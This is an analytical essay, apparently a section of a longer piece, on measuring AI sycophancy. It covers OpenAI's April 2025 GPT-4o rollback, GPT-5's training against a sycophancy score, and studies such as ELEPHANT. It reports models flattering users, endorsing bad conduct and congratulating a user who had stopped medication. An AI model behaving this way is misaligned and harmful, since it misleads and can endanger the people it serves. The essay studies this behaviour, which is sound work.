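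In a library of sycophancy examples, the invented reply "Doubling sales is a great hook!" would count as a success because it praises a false claim. A near-miss could open just as warmly but then point out that going from 40 sales to 60 is a 50% increase.

### Measures before 2025

Researchers first measured sycophancy as agreement with the user. In tests that Perez and colleagues published in 2022, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, and Klem and Peters report that some models scored above 90%. Sharma and colleagues later found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma's team also found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. These findings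 gave developers reason to be wary of rewarding a model for users' approval.

Flattery has received less study than agreement. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers published since 2023 in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Of these, 44 covered models that openly side with a user's factual or logical error, but only 12 covered explicit praise of the user's work, abilities or character. Early in 2025, a developer could easily have tested whether a model would abandon a correct answer under pressure, but would have needed to do more original work to test whether it praised bad ideas.

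### The GPT-4o update

The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own.

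The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, did too. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. Training had already pushed the model towards replies that get a thumbs-up, so good ratings in the A/B tests were weak evidence that the replies were better in any other way.

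OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. The testers didn't single out sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

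The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes ChatGPT uncritically praising virtually any idea. Some replies were dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them on speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

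OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is plausible, but later evidence suggests feedback is only part of the reason models are sycophantic. Yang and colleagues tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

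The thumbs reward could still have caused the April problem. Sycophancy increased suddenly between two versions of one model, and a new reward could cause that even if most sycophancy comes from earlier training. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the earlier training data was written by larger models that had gone through preference training.

Besides committing to let qualitative signals block a launch, OpenAI promised in its longer account to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let volunteers try some models early. Georgetown Law noted in July that OpenAI had not published the benchmarks it used to decide on releases or the technical details of its fixes, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept these promises.

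### A score becomes a reward

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, describes the next step. OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward in training. The company explains that changing a model's instructions is easy but has less effect than further training.

OpenAI reports two kinds of result, both comparing GPT-5 with the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the one it had withdrawn.

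| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5's fast model | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in live use, free users | Baseline | −69% | Not reported |
| Change in live use, paid users | Baseline | −75% | Not reported |

The live figures come from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. They are valuable because they show what happened in ordinary use, whereas the offline prompts were chosen as likely to provoke a bad response. The fast model's offline score fell by 64%, which is roughly consistent with the live figures.

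The card doesn't report how common sycophancy was initially. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 100 sycophantic replies per thousand to about 31, or from 10 to about three. The card also doesn't state whether a person or a model assigned the scores, or whether OpenAI used the same scorer for training and testing. If OpenAI used the same one, the better offline score is weak evidence of better replies.

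OpenAI gives more evidence for its measure of factual errors than for its measure of sycophancy. People independently checked claims that a judge model had extracted, and they agreed with the model on 75% of them. Researchers examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did. The section on sycophancy reports no comparison with human judgments.

OpenAI soon began testing for related problems. In its August system card, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency is hard to measure, partly because it seems to be rare. By October it had a new evaluation set for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company had also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

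### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Users soon complained of the opposite fault, that GPT-5 was too cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. On 15 August, eight days after publishing the system card, OpenAI announced a friendlier version. The company said users would notice small touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, 2025). In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced another model as "warmer". Complaints that this model was overfamiliar led to the check that found the goblins.

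We would expect these complaints if OpenAI had trained on a one-sided measure. If a score only penalises flattery, a reply with no warmth gets the best mark. The system card reports how far sycophancy fell but gives no matching figure for needlessly cold replies.

But the complaints don't prove that the sycophancy score caused the coldness. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and some users may have missed the flattery. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) says that people had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and had openly rebelled when it changed. A complaint about coldness from a user who missed the flattery could mean that the training had worked.

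It is also unclear whether the August tests of the friendlier version distinguished warmth from flattery or were unable to detect small amounts of flattery. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. Judged cases could make the difference clearer. "Great start" is fair comment on a promising draft but flattery on a hopeless one, so a library should contain both cases, and a good measure should tell them apart. Klem and Peters also cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, which is another reason to measure both warmth and sycophancy.

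### Wider forms of sycophancy

A model can flatter people without praising them or agreeing with a false statement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image that a person tries to maintain in front of others. They define *social sycophancy* as protecting a user's face too much. Their test, ELEPHANT, looks for five behaviours:

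- validating the user's feelings without criticism
- endorsing bad conduct
- hedging where plain guidance would be better
- suggesting ways to cope when the user needs to change the situation
- accepting a doubtful assumption in the question

The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, and gave them to eight models. On average, the models validated the user's feelings in 76% of replies, while people did so in 22%. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the top comment said the poster was at fault, the models still sided with the poster 42% of the time. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

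GPT-4o did most of the scoring, so the researchers checked it against people. Three annotators labelled 150 examples of each behaviour, and GPT-4o matched the majority more than 83% of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.65. The annotators knew the project and had discussed their disagreements after a pilot round, so outsiders might agree less. OpenAI's account of its sycophancy score doesn't include this kind of check.

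The Decoder reports similar results from a 2026 study in *Science*. People affirmed users' actions 39% of the time, while eleven models did so 77% to 94% of the time.

Training against obvious flattery seems to have left some of this behaviour in place. Klem and Peters describe a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which one model played the user in 20-turn conversations and a judge model rated overt praise or sycophancy. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78, which supports OpenAI's claim of a large reduction. But Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 remains substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

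Klem and Peters used the Reddit part of ELEPHANT to compare four newer models, both in the consumer app and through the API that developers use to build products. They combined results for validation, indirectness, framing and *moral sycophancy*. To test for moral sycophancy, they told a model about the same conflict from each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old was angry that his mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother told the story. A model that told both of them they weren't at fault counted as sycophantic.

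| Model | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app, perhaps because companies add instructions to make their products friendly, though the study can't identify the cause. A team that tests only the API may therefore underestimate the sycophancy its users see. DeepSeek's rate of moral sycophancy differed greatly in the other direction, at 43.0% in the app and 82.3% through the API, but its overall figure doesn't show this.

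These percentages don't measure rates of harm. Klem and Peters note that validation can be appropriate empathy and that one Reddit community's verdicts aren't the moral truth. The figures also come from disputes where someone is probably at fault, so they are weak evidence of how often flattery occurs in ordinary conversations.

Conversation length also matters. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which its model Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. Most tests involve only one or a few messages, so they could miss this difference.

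Results vary so much partly because researchers disagree about what sycophancy is. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute an answer, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour, from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of all the experts' average ratings was 0.96. The experts broadly agreed about unwarranted praise but not about softened feedback or a deferential tone.

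A library for sycophancy would therefore need several judges per entry and separate labels for agreement, praise and validation. It should also record how users perceive the replies. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that existing studies don't evaluate this.

### How the two scores do on the readiness tests

In 2025, OpenAI trained on thumbs ratings in the April update and on a sycophancy score in GPT-5. The table compares what OpenAI has published about each score with the five tests for the invented tact team and the advice to keep one measure out of training.

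| Test | Thumbs ratings, April | Sycophancy score, August |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed near-misses | No sign that OpenAI ran one | Unknown |
| Ranking replies to one request | Unknown | Unknown |
| Best-of-n at rising n | Unknown | Unknown |
| Short training run | Partly met: trial users liked the result, but no launch test tracked sycophancy | Partly met: sycophancy fell in live use, by OpenAI's own measure |
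| Stopping rule | Apparently not met | Unknown |
| Measure kept out of training | Testers' impressions, which OpenAI overrode | Unknown inside OpenAI; outside tests give mixed results |

The record doesn't show that either score fully passed any of these tests. For the August score, this is mostly because OpenAI has published so little. The company may have compared the score with thousands of human labels without saying so. Outsiders could settle much of the question if OpenAI published the scoring instructions, how often the scores matched people's judgments, and how common sycophancy was before and after training.

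The thumbs ratings would probably have failed a test on near-misses, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. They could still have passed the half of the training test that depends on whether people prefer the new model's replies, because the trial users liked the update. But for sycophancy, the people comparing replies should not be the people the replies flatter.

OpenAI describes deciding what to do about the testers' doubts after the other results had come in, and doesn't mention a rule for when such doubts should stop a launch. Its later promise to consider qualitative signals is an improvement, but OpenAI doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to stop one.

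### Would a library have stopped the launch?

On one reading, a library of judged cases would have prevented the April launch. Staff already knew about the risk, and nobody needs a precise definition to see that a model shouldn't congratulate someone who has stopped taking medication and hears radio signals through the walls. Staff could have sent a fixed set of requests to the old and new models and counted the sycophantic replies. Suppose the old model flattered users in 15% of its replies and the new one in 30%. With 120 replies from each, staff would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

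The opposite reading is that the warnings were too vague for a library to help. "Slightly off" is not a specific quality, and some testers were thinking about tone and style. A library covers only the qualities someone has chosen. If OpenAI had built one for sycophancy in 2024, it might have followed the research of the time and filled it with factual disputes about subjects like mathematics or geography. Such a library could have missed that the April model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI also launched the update despite having evidence against it. Managers who trusted the trial users over their own testers might have trusted those users over a library too.

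The testers' warning is also hard to evaluate, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they find something slightly off in every new model, their remark was little reason to stop this one.

The first reading is right only if the library already contained everyday requests that invite flattery or reassurance and staff ran them before the launch. The second is right about the warning the testers gave, but the testers could have made it more specific. Ten testers could each have picked five replies that felt wrong, added the old model's replies to the same requests, and written down what bothered them. Colleagues could then have judged the 50 pairs without knowing which model wrote which reply. If they had noticed the same excessive praise in many of the new replies, OpenAI could have named the fault and weighed examples of it against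 the A/B tests. This would have delayed the launch by perhaps a few days, which is about as long as the faulty version stayed in use.
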